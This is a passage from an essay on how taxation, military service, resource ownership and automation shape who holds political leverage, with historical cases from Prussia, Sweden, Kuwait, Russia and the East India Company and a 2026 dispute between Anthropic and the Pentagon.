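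Under the three-class system, the landowners' tactic had a drawback, because industrialists who paid more tax also got more votes. The reforms of the early 1890s made this less of a problem. Land tax now went to municipalities instead of the state, which would have lowered many landowners' ranking, so the new rules counted municipal taxes as well. Some large estates lay outside any municipality and paid no municipal tax. The rules let their owners keep their votes by crediting them with the tax they would have owed under the old law.

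A legislature could tax AI heavily because AI owners are politically weak, and their payments would then be evidence of that weakness. Even a rule that explicitly linked votes to tax wouldn't be secure, since whoever controls the legislature can change what counts as tax.

### People who paid for a vote, and people who avoided one

Hamburg provides some evidence that ordinary people will pay to vote. Until 1896 a man had to buy citizenship for 30 marks before he could vote for the city-state's parliament. A new law made citizenship free for men who had paid tax on an income of at least 1,200 marks in each of the previous five years. People who earned less could choose to be taxed as if they earned 1,200. Niehuss reports that the number paying tax at exactly this level rose from 15,904 in 1896 to 24,295 in 1897, and to 51,308 by 1904, which the legislators had not expected. Rising wages probably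 account for part of the increase, but a rise of more than half in one year suggests that many people wanted the vote.

Many wealthier men in Hamburg did not want to become citizens. Citizens could be elected to unpaid public office and could not refuse, so merchants who preferred to spend their time on business stayed away. The new law required men with higher incomes to become citizens or pay double income tax. Some got out of it by falling behind on their taxes and letting the authorities seize their property, because men in arrears lost the vote. Like the medieval lords in Boucoyannis's account, they experienced representation as a duty. The old merchant families already ran the city, and a rich man whose interests they looked after had little to gain from a vote of his own.

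### Sweden's local votes

Sweden's local government laws of 1862 gave people and companies more votes the more taxed income and property they had. In towns nobody could have more than 100 votes, but the countryside at first had no limit. In *Capital and Ideology* (2020), the economist Thomas Piketty reports that in 1871, 54 rural municipalities each had a single voter with more than half the votes. Sweden had more than 2,000 rural municipalities, so complete control by one voter was rare, although a large landowner or company could dominate a local meeting with much less than half the votes.

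These votes also affected national politics, because local voters chose the county councils, which chose most of the upper house of parliament. The effects on policy resemble those in Prussia. Björn Tyrefors Hinnerich, Erik Lindgren and Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2017) find in *Political Power, Resistance to Technological Change and Economic Development* that investment in railways rose where the voting rules moved power from landowners to industrialists.

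In 1900 Sweden, which later became known for equality, had some of the most unequal voting laws in western Europe, according to economic historian Erik Bengtsson's *The Swedish Sonderweg in Question*. A reform completed in 1909 limited each voter in local elections to 40 votes. In December 1918 parliament agreed to equal votes, which ruled out extra votes for the rich and any votes for companies.

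### Businesses that still vote in London

Companies still appoint voters in elections in the City of London, the small financial district at the centre of the capital. Britain abolished the business vote in other local elections in 1969, but the City kept it, and a 2002 Act extended it to companies. The City has fewer than 10,000 residents and several hundred thousand workers, and voters appointed by businesses outnumber residents in most of its wards.

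The number of voters a firm can appoint depends on how many people work for it in the City of London, not on how much tax it pays. A firm with fewer than ten workers appoints one voter. Larger firms appoint one for every five workers up to 50, and one more for every 50 after that. Under the present rules, automation would reduce the number of voters a firm can appoint. A bank with 1,050 workers could appoint 30, but if it replaced all but 50 of the workers with AI, it could appoint only ten, even if its profits and tax bill had doubled. Its appointees vote in secret, so the bank can't check whether they voted as it wanted. The privilege is minor, because the City's council has no power over national taxation, but it is one of the few surviving cases of formal representation for firms.

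### How the Prussian and Swedish systems ended

By 1910 almost every party in Prussia disliked the three-class system, but they could not agree on a replacement, and a government reform bill failed. The First World War made the question urgent. Critics had long objected that the richest man risked no more of his life for his country than the poorest, and by 1917 millions of third-class voters had served at the front. That year the Kaiser promised reform, and in July he promised equal votes. Munitions workers who went on strike in January 1918 demanded equal votes in Prussia, among other things. The lower house, elected under the old rules, still voted against equality in May. In November sailors mutinied at Kiel, soldiers joined them, and the monarchy collapsed within days. On 12 November the revolutionary government announced equal votes for men and women.

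Sweden stayed out of the First World War and had no revolution. More than 100,000 workers held a three-day strike for the vote in 1902, and there were large protests over food in 1917. The Conservatives in the upper house still resisted reform until late 1918, after the German monarchy had fallen and they had reason to fear the same at home.

In Prussia the pressure depended on the state needing workers and soldiers. The strike mattered because the army needed shells, and the mutiny succeeded because the government had no other force to send. A state with automated factories and autonomous weapons would have had much less to fear from either. The Swedish case is less clear. Bengtsson gives much of the credit to unusually well-organised popular movements. Lund University's *How Sweden went from 'least democratic' to welfare state* describes his view that temperance societies and free churches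 taught people how to organise, and that excluding nearly everybody from politics united them against a small elite. People don't need jobs to form a temperance society, so this kind of pressure might survive automation. But these movements had been active for decades before the Conservatives gave in, which suggests that organisation was not enough without the threat of revolution. That threat was credible partly because the Swedish army consisted of conscripts, who might have refused to fire on a crowd.

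In both countries, the largest taxpayers still supplied much of the state's revenue in 1918, but they lost their extra votes anyway. If revenue had been the decisive consideration, the new governments should have hesitated to offend them, but those governments were more concerned about workers and soldiers.

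## Political voice in exchange for military service

Bellicist theory offers a reason why soldiers mattered more than taxpayers in 1918. A ruler can put off most spending, but he can't put off defending against an invasion, so people whose help he needs in a war should be able to demand a great deal in return.

Tilly describes how collecting men and money for such wars required tax offices, courts and police, which outlasted each war and made the next one easier to fight. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and taxes and debts that went up in wartime seldom came down. The concessions that European rulers made in the process also lasted, and left them exposed to courts, assemblies and people who could withdraw their credit or expertise.

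### Money and men

War finance gives leverage to merchants, bankers and landowners, while military service gives it to soldiers, most of whom are poor. In a later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly contrasts states such as the Dutch Republic, which paid for war by making deals with merchants, with states such as Russia, which had few merchants and forced the resources out of peasants with the help of landlords.

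For centuries, a ruler with enough money didn't need his own people to fight. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage's *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012) cites estimates that foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army in the seventeenth century and more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. A ruler who hires foreigners has to please his lenders but can neglect his peasants. He has to offer ordinary men something only when he needs more soldiers than he can hire and needs them to fight willingly.

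A state that buys autonomous weapons is much like one that hired mercenaries, since both turn money directly into force. Automation could therefore take leverage away from the people who fight wars without reducing the leverage of those who finance them.

### The vote as a promise to soldiers

Even a ruler who needs willing soldiers could pay them in money or land, so the theory has to explain why he would give them votes. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, answer with a mathematical model in which a rich elite governs a poor majority and occasionally has to fight a foreign enemy. The elite wins only if enough of the poor fight hard. Fighting hard is costly to a soldier, and the state catches only some of those who shirk. Anyone it catches loses all future benefits from the government. A soldier will fight hard if:

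**d × p × (value of keeping the benefits − value of losing them) ≥ c**

Here c is what he loses by fighting hard, p is the chance that the state catches him if he shirks, and d is a discount factor slightly below 1, because the benefits come later.

Suppose c is 10 and p is one half. Ignoring the discount, the benefits must be worth at least 20 to him. The elite could promise him 2 a year for ten years, but once the danger has passed it would have little reason to keep paying. If he thinks the payments will stop after four years, he expects only 8 in total and won't fight hard.

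The vote solves this problem because the poor are a majority and can then set taxes and benefits themselves. The elite still has to keep its promise of the vote after the war is over. In the model it does so because another war is most likely soon after the last one, and cheated citizens would not fight in it. By the time peace is secure, the voters already control policy. If the risk of war were the same in every year of peace, the vote would add nothing, because a promise of money would be just as believable as a promise of the vote.

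Ticchi and Vindigni conclude that democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. If the elite would lose little in a defeat, it offers soldiers nothing. If it would lose nearly everything, it won't dare break a promise to pay them, so soldiers believe the promise and the elite can keep its monopoly of power. The elite grants the vote when the threat is between these extremes, and only if soldiers stand to lose so much by fighting that modest benefits won't persuade them.

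They use this to explain why Prussia and Britain developed differently. Prussia had no natural borders and faced powerful neighbours on several sides. Its rulers abolished serfdom in 1807, after Napoleon had defeated their army, and adopted mass conscription in 1814. Imperial Germany added sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance soon afterwards and pensions in 1889, while Prussia kept its three-class franchise. Britain, an island, had less to fear from losing a war on the continent. It introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 Parliament extended the vote to all men and many women, which raised the electorate from 8 million to 21 million.

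The explanation is neat, but Ticchi and Vindigni have no measure of the threat that is independent of the outcome, so it's hard to see what evidence would have counted against it. The Kaiser's promise of equal votes in 1917 also fits the model poorly. Germany was then fighting for its survival, and the model predicts that a promise of money should have been enough in such a war.

The model also assumes that an elite can never take back power it has given up. This may be reasonable while the state still needs voters as soldiers, but it is much less so if the state later finds another way to fight.

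### Conscription without votes, and votes without war

Many autocracies have raised mass armies without sharing power. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription, in which property owners had no exemption and nobody could pay for a substitute, to 1813 in Prussia, 1873 in Japan, 1874 in Russia and 1953 in China. Prussian men waited until 1918 for equal votes in Prussian elections, and Japanese men waited until 1925 for the vote. Russia got an elected national parliament only after the revolution of 1905, and China still has no competitive national elections. France gave all men the vote in 1848, before it introduced universal conscription in 1905.

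One reason may be that rulers can make men fight without conceding as much. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model the only punishment for shirking is the loss of future benefits, but real armies have also shot deserters. Rulers can also persuade men to fight. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites who needed mass armies provided public services, took less for themselves and taught people to see themselves as one nation. Soldiers who believe the country is theirs may fight hard for it even if they can't vote.

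The vote has also spread in peacetime. Britain extended it in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without a major European war. Ticchi and Vindigni acknowledge this and attribute the reforms to fear of revolution and rivalry within the elite. New Zealand was at peace when it gave women the vote in 1893. Ticchi and Vindigni's list of reforms from the time of the First World War includes Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which were all neutral, and Norway's reform came in 1913, before the war began. Neutral countries did call up troops and worry about invasion, so the theory could be extended to cover some of them, but it would then predict less.

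More recent wars have mostly damaged democracy. *War and Democratic Backsliding*, which uses data on all conflicts since 1948, finds that the start of a conflict causes a large fall in democracy that continues for nearly a decade and does not reverse. Governments censor the press, purge judges and suspend constitutions. The fall appears only in some kinds of conflict, including civil wars and wars that the government wins. Civil wars are a poor test of Ticchi and Vindigni's model, since a government fighting its own citizens is not trying to win the whole population's loyalty. But the findings do count against the broader idea that war makes rulers share power.

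In some cases the link between service and the vote is explicit. Italy's electoral law of 1912 gave the vote to men in their twenties with little money or schooling only if they had served in the armed forces. American Republicans argued in 1869 that black men had earned the vote by fighting for the Union in the Civil War. In 1918 President Wilson asked the Senate to approve votes for women as a war measure, because the country depended on women's work. Politicians may have used the argument for reforms they wanted anyway, but they evidently thought it would persuade reluctant people.

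A weaker version of the theory still holds. A state that needs large numbers of people to fight willingly has to give them something in return, and the vote is one of several things it can offer. What they get seems to depend on how well organised they are and how frightened the government is, as the German mutiny of 1918 suggests.

### Weapons that need fewer people

States may have needed mass armies for only a fairly short period. Onorato and colleagues collected figures on army size for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and compared 443 cases of a country at war in a given year. They looked for sudden changes around three dates: the French Revolution in 1789, the first major military use of railways in 1859, and the arrival of effective cruise missiles in about 1970. Their method compares each country with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries don't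 affect the result.

| Date | Change in average size of forces at war | Change in share of population mobilised |
|---|---|---|
| After 1789 | No clear change | No clear change |
| After 1859 | 2.0 million more | 2.1 percentage points more |
| After 1970 | 1.2 million fewer | 2.0 percentage points fewer |

Before railways, a large army had to live off the land it marched through, and an army of millions would have starved. Railways made it possible to feed armies of that size. Later, guided weapons allowed states to destroy targets from far away, which made massed troops less useful and easier to hit. Onorato and colleagues found that each additional 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime. The two world wars account for much of this pattern, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970, so the later fall in army size is less certain than the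 earlier rise. Nuclear weapons appeared in the same decades as guided weapons, and the data can't fully separate their effects.

Most Western men and women gained the vote in roughly the same period that states fielded mass armies. Industrialisation, mass schooling and the growth of trade unions also took place in that period, so the timing alone can't show which of these mattered. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilised a larger share of their people, by a little over one percentage point. This fits the idea that voters are more willing to fight, but it doesn't show that the need for soldiers led states to extend the vote.

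Weapons can also let a ruler fight his own subjects with fewer people. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, traced the spread of 29 military technologies through all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), the 29 include small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters, all of which a government could use against its own population. These weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. Hariri and Wingender find that this rapid spread held back democratisation around the world.

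Speed matters because economic growth also strengthens the people who might resist. In nineteenth-century Europe, the machine gun arrived in societies that already had large cities, newspapers and organised workers. A ruler elsewhere could import the same gun before his country had any of these. Wingender told the magazine Scientia that autocrats with cheaper and better arms need less money and fewer loyal men, so they have less reason to offer representation in return for taxes or conscription, which is the bargain that bellicist theories describe.

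Tilly had reached a similar conclusion about states that got their armies from abroad. European rulers built their forces through long struggles with their subjects that limited both sides. Many former colonies instead received weapons and training from the United States or the Soviet Union, without such a struggle. Tilly thought this was why their armed forces so often overshadowed every other organisation and had such a strong incentive to seize power. Autonomous weapons could put a rich country in the same position, even if it bought them at home, because its government would no longer have to bargain with its people to get an army.

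### Reward and refusal

Automation threatens two kinds of leverage that soldiers have. They can demand a reward for fighting a foreign enemy, which is the subject of Ticchi and Vindigni's model, and they can refuse to act against their own people. Even a small force can refuse, and it can do so in peacetime. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, a force of a few hundred men, refused, and the coup collapsed within a day.

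All 29 of Hariri and Wingender's technologies left soldiers some power to refuse orders, because somebody still had to fire the gun or drive the tank. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that robot soldiers may carry out orders that human soldiers would resist. It compares this to rulers' old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group, so that the police would have less sympathy for the people they had to control. Robots would not need ethnic resentment to obey, and they would be hard to bribe.

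Soldiers could lose most of their leverage while they still greatly outnumber the machines. Suppose a government needs 50,000 troops to hold its capital during an uprising, but can trust only 30,000 of the 200,000 in its army. It has to worry about what the rest want. If it buys machines that can do the work of 25,000 troops, it can hold the capital with those machines and the trusted soldiers, and it no longer needs the other 170,000 soldiers still in its army to keep power.

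Armed forces have not come close to replacing people with machines in a major war. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, and Ukraine lowered its minimum mobilisation age from 27 to 25 in April 2024, even though both sides were using huge numbers of drones. Those drones needed pilots, technicians and people to carry them to the front. Even with its advanced weapons, the United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. If bellicist theory is right, soldiers in these countries should still have considerable leverage over their governments, which need them to fight foreign enemies. The example of the capital suggests that soldiers may lose the power to refuse domestic orders before they lose this leverage, since a government needs far fewer machines to control one city than to hold a front line.

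Some readers of the essay doubted that machines could control a population. One argued that governments win occupations by persuading people to accept their authority, and that no realistic number of robots could protect mines and factories from a hostile population unless the government was prepared to kill or expel everybody. Defenders of the essay replied that a government that needs only minerals and robots has less use for people's acceptance. The disagreement is about how brutal a government is willing to be and how much it still needs the population to work. If AI has also replaced most workers, the need for labor restrains the government less.

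Another commenter objected that infantry could defeat armoured knights by about 1500, yet democracy did not follow for centuries. This is a good objection to any theory in which weapons alone determine who rules. One possible answer, from a further comment, is that soldiers gain a say when they are numerous and also skilled and prosperous enough to organise, as the heavy infantry and rowers of ancient Athens were. On that view, small teams of drone operators with scarce skills might for a time have more leverage than conscripts ever had.

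### Owning, commanding and disabling

When soldiers lose leverage, AI owners do not necessarily gain it, because a government may own its weapons outright. Three different people can hold legal title to a weapon, command over it and technical control of it, and each can withhold something different.

| Position | What this person can withhold | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling shareholder of the weapons firm | Future deliveries and investment | Months or years |
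| Officer or official who commands the weapons | Their use in a particular operation | Minutes |
| Engineer or operator who can cut off software, data links or access codes | The weapons' ability to work at all | Seconds for a data link, perhaps months for an update |

A person's leverage depends on how easily the ruler can replace them, and therefore on how much time the ruler has to do so. A government can look for another supplier if a shareholder threatens to stop deliveries next year, but it may have only hours to replace an officer who refuses to launch during an uprising. Under this theory, the advantage goes to whoever can withhold force when the ruler needs it, and that person may be a general or a civil servant who owns no shares.

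An owner can be in this position too, if the weapons rely on a service that his company keeps running. In September 2022, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to the waters around Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, confirmed a year later that he had refused. He could refuse because SpaceX was still operating the satellites. A firm that sells AI as a continuing service can also refuse, and it can try to set conditions in advance, as the AI company Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

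States have seldom tolerated private control over force for long. Tilly describes how kings depended on great lords to bring their own armies to war, but also feared them as rivals. The Tudors broke up the lords' bands of armed men and pulled down their fortresses, and in France Richelieu began to do the same in the 1620s. Kings had good reason to disarm the lords, because someone who owns and commands armed force is more dangerous to a ruler than someone who only sells it. The East India Company, which owned and commanded its own army, was a later exception to this pattern.

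A ruler who gets rid of independent lords and citizen soldiers still depends on whoever operates the force that replaces them. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys from abroad and trained them as soldiers, partly to rely less on local supporters. In 1250 some of these soldiers, known as Mamluks, killed the sultan, who legally owned them, and Mamluks then ruled the country for more than 250 years.

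The rules for giving orders can create this kind of leverage or remove it. Suppose five officials have access to a fleet of autonomous weapons. If all five must approve an attack, any one of them can stop it, and each has as much leverage as if he controlled the whole fleet. If any one can approve it alone, no single refusal matters, because the ruler can ask another official. A ruler who fears refusal will prefer the second rule or keep the approval codes himself. He would still need engineers to maintain the system, and whoever trains the software could decide in advance which orders it will carry out.

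Even officials with a real veto would probably not win rights for anyone else. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite gives soldiers the vote because it has to make a believable promise to a large part of the population. A ruler who depends on five officials and twenty engineers can offer each of them money, promotion or a share in power, and he gives up much less than he would by conceding to millions. He can also watch them closely and replace any he distrusts before a crisis. The officials and engineers would have an informal, insecure political voice and little reason to use it on behalf of the soldiers they had replaced.

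## When the state takes the asset instead of bargaining

A government might take away the source of AI owners' power, as the Tudors did with the great lords. That would undermine the prediction that owners gain political voice, because an owner can't withhold an asset that the state has already taken and knows how to run.

### What seizure does to leverage

In the earlier example of automation, AI owners paid 70 in tax and the state could collect 40% of it without their cooperation, which gave them leverage of 42. Suppose that the state could take over the models and data centres and still collect 95% of the revenue. The formula R(1 − s) then gives:

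**70 × (1 − 0.95) = 3.5**

The owners' leverage falls by more than 90%, although their assets still produce most of the state's revenue. It is lower than wage earners' leverage after automation, which was 6, even though wage earners paid a seventh as much tax. On these numbers, owners have more leverage than wage earners only if s is below about 0.91.

Even 3.5 may be too high, because a state that seizes a business gets the profit that the owners used to keep as well as the tax. If the 70 is a 35% tax on profits of 200, a government that ran the business and earned only half as much as its owners did would make 100, which is 30 more than it collected in tax. Leaving other costs aside, a government gains from seizure whenever it could earn a larger share of the old profit than it takes in tax. It therefore has more reason to seize a lightly taxed company than a heavily taxed one.

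Governments nevertheless leave most profitable companies in private hands. Some couldn't run the business, some would lose in court, and nearly all have to consider other owners, who will stop investing if they expect to be next. A seized company may also lose value. Suppose seized AI assets bring the state 95% of the old revenue in the first year, 60% in the second and 30% in the third, as researchers leave and the models fall behind. Over three years the state collects about 130 instead of 210, so the owners' leverage averages about 27 a year. A government that expects to last should probably bargain with them, but one that is losing a war may care only about the first year.

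### Merchants and oil in Kuwait and Qatar

Before oil, the ruler of Kuwait lived largely on what merchants paid him in customs duties, pearling taxes and loans. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how much influence this gave them. When Sheikh Mubarak raised taxes in about 1910, several leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain. He cancelled the taxes and worked hard to bring the merchants back. Because they could sail their boats elsewhere, he could collect little without their consent.

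In 1938 Kuwait's leading families elected a council, which took over much of the administration and tried to control the money a foreign oil company had begun paying the ruler. He dissolved it after about six months. Once exports began in 1946, oil brought him far more than the merchants ever had. Crystal describes what followed as an exchange of formal power for wealth. The merchants gave up their claim to take part in decisions, and the rulers made them rich through contracts, protection from foreign competitors and generous prices for their land. Qatar's merchants were fewer and weaker. They also lost influence, and had to compete with ruling family members who went into business.

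In both countries a foreign company produced the revenue and paid it to the ruler, who also had armed followers and British protection. The ruling families gained political voice, and the rulers' relatives took many of the senior posts in the new ministries. Ordinary citizens got schools, hospitals and government jobs.

Kuwait and Qatar are standard examples of rentier states. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's 1987 definition, much of a rentier state's income comes from abroad, few people work to produce it, and the government receives most of it. A state that owned AI data centres and sold their services to foreign customers would fit this definition closely. If private companies owned the data centres and paid tax on their profits, the state would fit it less well, because the government would receive only part of the income and would still have to deal with taxpayers.

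Oil income did not rule out formal representation in Kuwait, which has had an elected assembly for most of the period since 1963, with the power to question ministers and vote to remove them. One probable reason is that the ruler wanted support at home after Iraq claimed Kuwait as its territory in 1961. But Kuwait's rulers suspended the assembly in 1976, 1986 and 2024, and could do so without worrying that people would stop paying taxes.

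Two cases can't show whether this is a general pattern, and larger comparisons disagree. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters were less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. *The Big Oil Change* (Jørgen Andersen and Ross, 2014) re-examined the same data and found that oil did hold back democracy from the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that foreign companies had kept. If this is right, the political effect of a valuable asset depends heavily on whether the state or a private company receives the income.

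### Russian oil before and after Yukos

Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal's *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010) compares five former Soviet republics that had similar institutions in 1991 but made different decisions about who would own their oil and gas. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept state control, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan brought in foreign companies, and Russia sold most of its oil industry to Russian private owners. A government that owns the oil can take the money directly, so it has little reason to build a good tax system. Jones Luong and Weinthal argue that domestic private owners and their government both benefit from clear tax rules, because the owners want a limit on what officials can demand and the government wants revenue it can count on.

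Russia didn't get such rules immediately. In the 1990s oil companies hid profits by selling oil cheaply to their own trading firms in low-tax regions, and officials made arbitrary demands. In August 1998 the government defaulted on its debt. Jones Luong and Weinthal argue that the crisis convinced the government and the oil companies that they needed each other, and over the next few years the two sides negotiated a new tax code. It cut the tax on profits from 35% to 24% and replaced several oil taxes with a single charge on extraction, which was harder to evade. This resembles the exchange that fiscal-contract theory describes, although only a small group of very rich men bargained with the government.

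In October 2003 police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of Yukos, then one of Russia's largest oil companies. He had funded opposition parties, and Yukos had lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes. The authorities demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes from Yukos. In December 2004 they auctioned its main production unit, Yuganskneftegaz, to an unknown firm for about $9.4 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days. The government maintained that it was enforcing the tax law, and Yukos had used low-tax regions aggressively. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2011 that Russia had violated the company's rights, but did not find that the case was a political pretext. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets.

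Under its new owner, Yuganskneftegaz produced about as much oil in 2005 as it had in 2004, since the wells and most of the workers were still there. For existing production, s was therefore close to 1. But growth in Russia's total oil output fell from about 9% in 2004 to about 2% in 2005, probably in part because private owners were reluctant to invest. The state had captured current income but given up some future income. This trade-off would be worse for AI, because an oil field can produce for decades while a leading model may be out of date within a year.

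Before 2003, private owners controlled most of the oil revenue and had considerable informal influence, while the state controlled the police and the army. Afterwards the president and the officials around him gained influence, and some of them joined the boards of state companies. Other oil owners mostly kept their fortunes and stayed out of opposition politics, much as Kuwait's merchants had done. Private ownership had helped produce a tax bargain, but the owners could not enforce it. Khodorkovsky had nothing like the Parliament that English creditors had after 1688, which had recently replaced a king.

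### The East India Company

The British government took control of the East India Company over a period of 85 years, even though the company had its own army, which ought to have made it harder to expropriate. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal, one of the richest provinces in India. By the early nineteenth century its army had roughly 200,000 men, most of them Indian. Many members of Parliament owned its shares or had made fortunes in its service.

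| Year | The Company's position | What the government took |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Nearly bankrupt, it needed a loan of £1.4 million | The right to see its correspondence on revenue and government, and a say in who governed its territory |
| 1784 | Still in financial trouble | Supervision of its political and military decisions, through a new Board of Control |
| 1813 | Its charter was due for renewal | Its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
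| 1833 | Its charter was due again | Its right to trade at all |
| 1858 | The Indian rebellion of 1857 had discredited it | Its territory, revenue and army |

The Company's influence slowed this down. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a harsher bill that would have given control of the Company to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company and its supporters campaigned against it, and the House of Lords rejected it, mainly because George III had let the lords know he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The ministry that proposed the bill fell, and the next one passed the milder act of 1784.

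The Company had less leverage than its army and revenue suggest because it depended on the British state for loans, naval support and a charter that Parliament could refuse to renew. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, within reach of the courts, while its army was months away by sea and could not be used against the government in London. When the Crown took over the army, many of the Company's European soldiers protested about their own terms of service, but nobody fought for the shareholders. The shareholders had little reason to want a fight, because the government had guaranteed them a 10.5% dividend in 1833 and continued to pay it out of Indian revenue.

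British ministers and Parliament gained the influence that the Company lost. Indians paid the land tax and filled the army's ranks, but they gained no vote and very little voice. Their rulers could collect most of the tax by force, so s in the formula was high. The rebellion of 1857 began when Indian soldiers refused orders and turned on their officers, using about as much leverage as soldiers have. After suppressing it, the British made themselves less dependent on Indian soldiers by raising the proportion of British troops in India and keeping most of the artillery in British hands.

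### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A recent American dispute tested whether an AI company could restrict how the government used its product when the government could buy from its rivals. This account relies mainly on the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. From the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but wanted to keep those two.

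Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected to giving a supplier a role in military operations. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception. In bargaining terms, Anthropic was seeking some informal political voice in exchange for a resource the military wanted.

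On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, an emergency supply law. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote that the company was trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with it. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

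Hegseth then designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic's brief to the appeals court in Washington explained that one designation was subject to review by that court, while a federal court in California was already considering the other (Anthropic, 2026). On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, and that officials later discussed how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, but agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

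A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The appeals court, which had declined in April to suspend the other designation, upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority also considered balancing the risks of new technology to be the secretary's responsibility, and found that he had acted within the law and the Constitution.

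The two sides also disagreed about what the Pentagon should do if it didn't trust Anthropic. At the appeal hearing in May, covered in Axios's *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add "new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer answered that a Pentagon that didn't trust the company could stop buying from it. On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings in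 favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic had less to withhold than it might appear. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the models already running on Pentagon systems, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. The Pentagon first warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation, but by the summer it was arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Anthropic's main leverage was that it could refuse to supply future versions, but other companies were ready to supply their own models. It did have some leverage in the short run, since the government gave itself six months to replace Claude and Trump threatened the company with criminal consequences if it didn't help during that time.

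The formula R(1 − s) measures only what the ruler would lose, and this dispute suggests comparing that loss with the harm the ruler can do to the other side. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, and more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. A company that sells to much of the economy may be more vulnerable to a government than a specialised weapons firm, because so many of its customers also want to sell to the government.

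Anthropic had the technology and the income from its customers, but the Pentagon had the force. Up to November 2026, the executive branch had gained more voice than the company. The executive branch had refused Anthropic's conditions and kept one of its two designations. Anthropic still had a formal right to sue, and used it to block the most damaging sanctions. Officials' interest in Mythos suggests that a company can regain some leverage by building something better than its rivals have. But the case provides little evidence about leverage from taxes, because the money at issue was the government's payment to the company.

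### How rival suppliers reduce leverage

AI owners have a general weakness, which Hegseth's remark about other suppliers illustrates. Suppose a ministry gets a benefit of 100 from the best AI model, 95 from the next best and 90 from a third, and any one of them could do all of its work. The ministry loses 5 if the best supplier refuses, 10 if the two best refuse together, and the full 100 only if all three refuse. The industry as a whole could therefore have enormous leverage even if each company had very little.

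Tax revenue works similarly. If one AI company shuts down its data centres to protest a tax, many of its customers will move to competitors, who will pay tax on the extra profits. The state loses only the tax on business that nobody else picks up. Free models that anyone can download and run further limit the damage a refusal can do, although they produce less taxable profit. Owners as a group should therefore be strongest where one company is far ahead of the rest, or where a few companies can coordinate.

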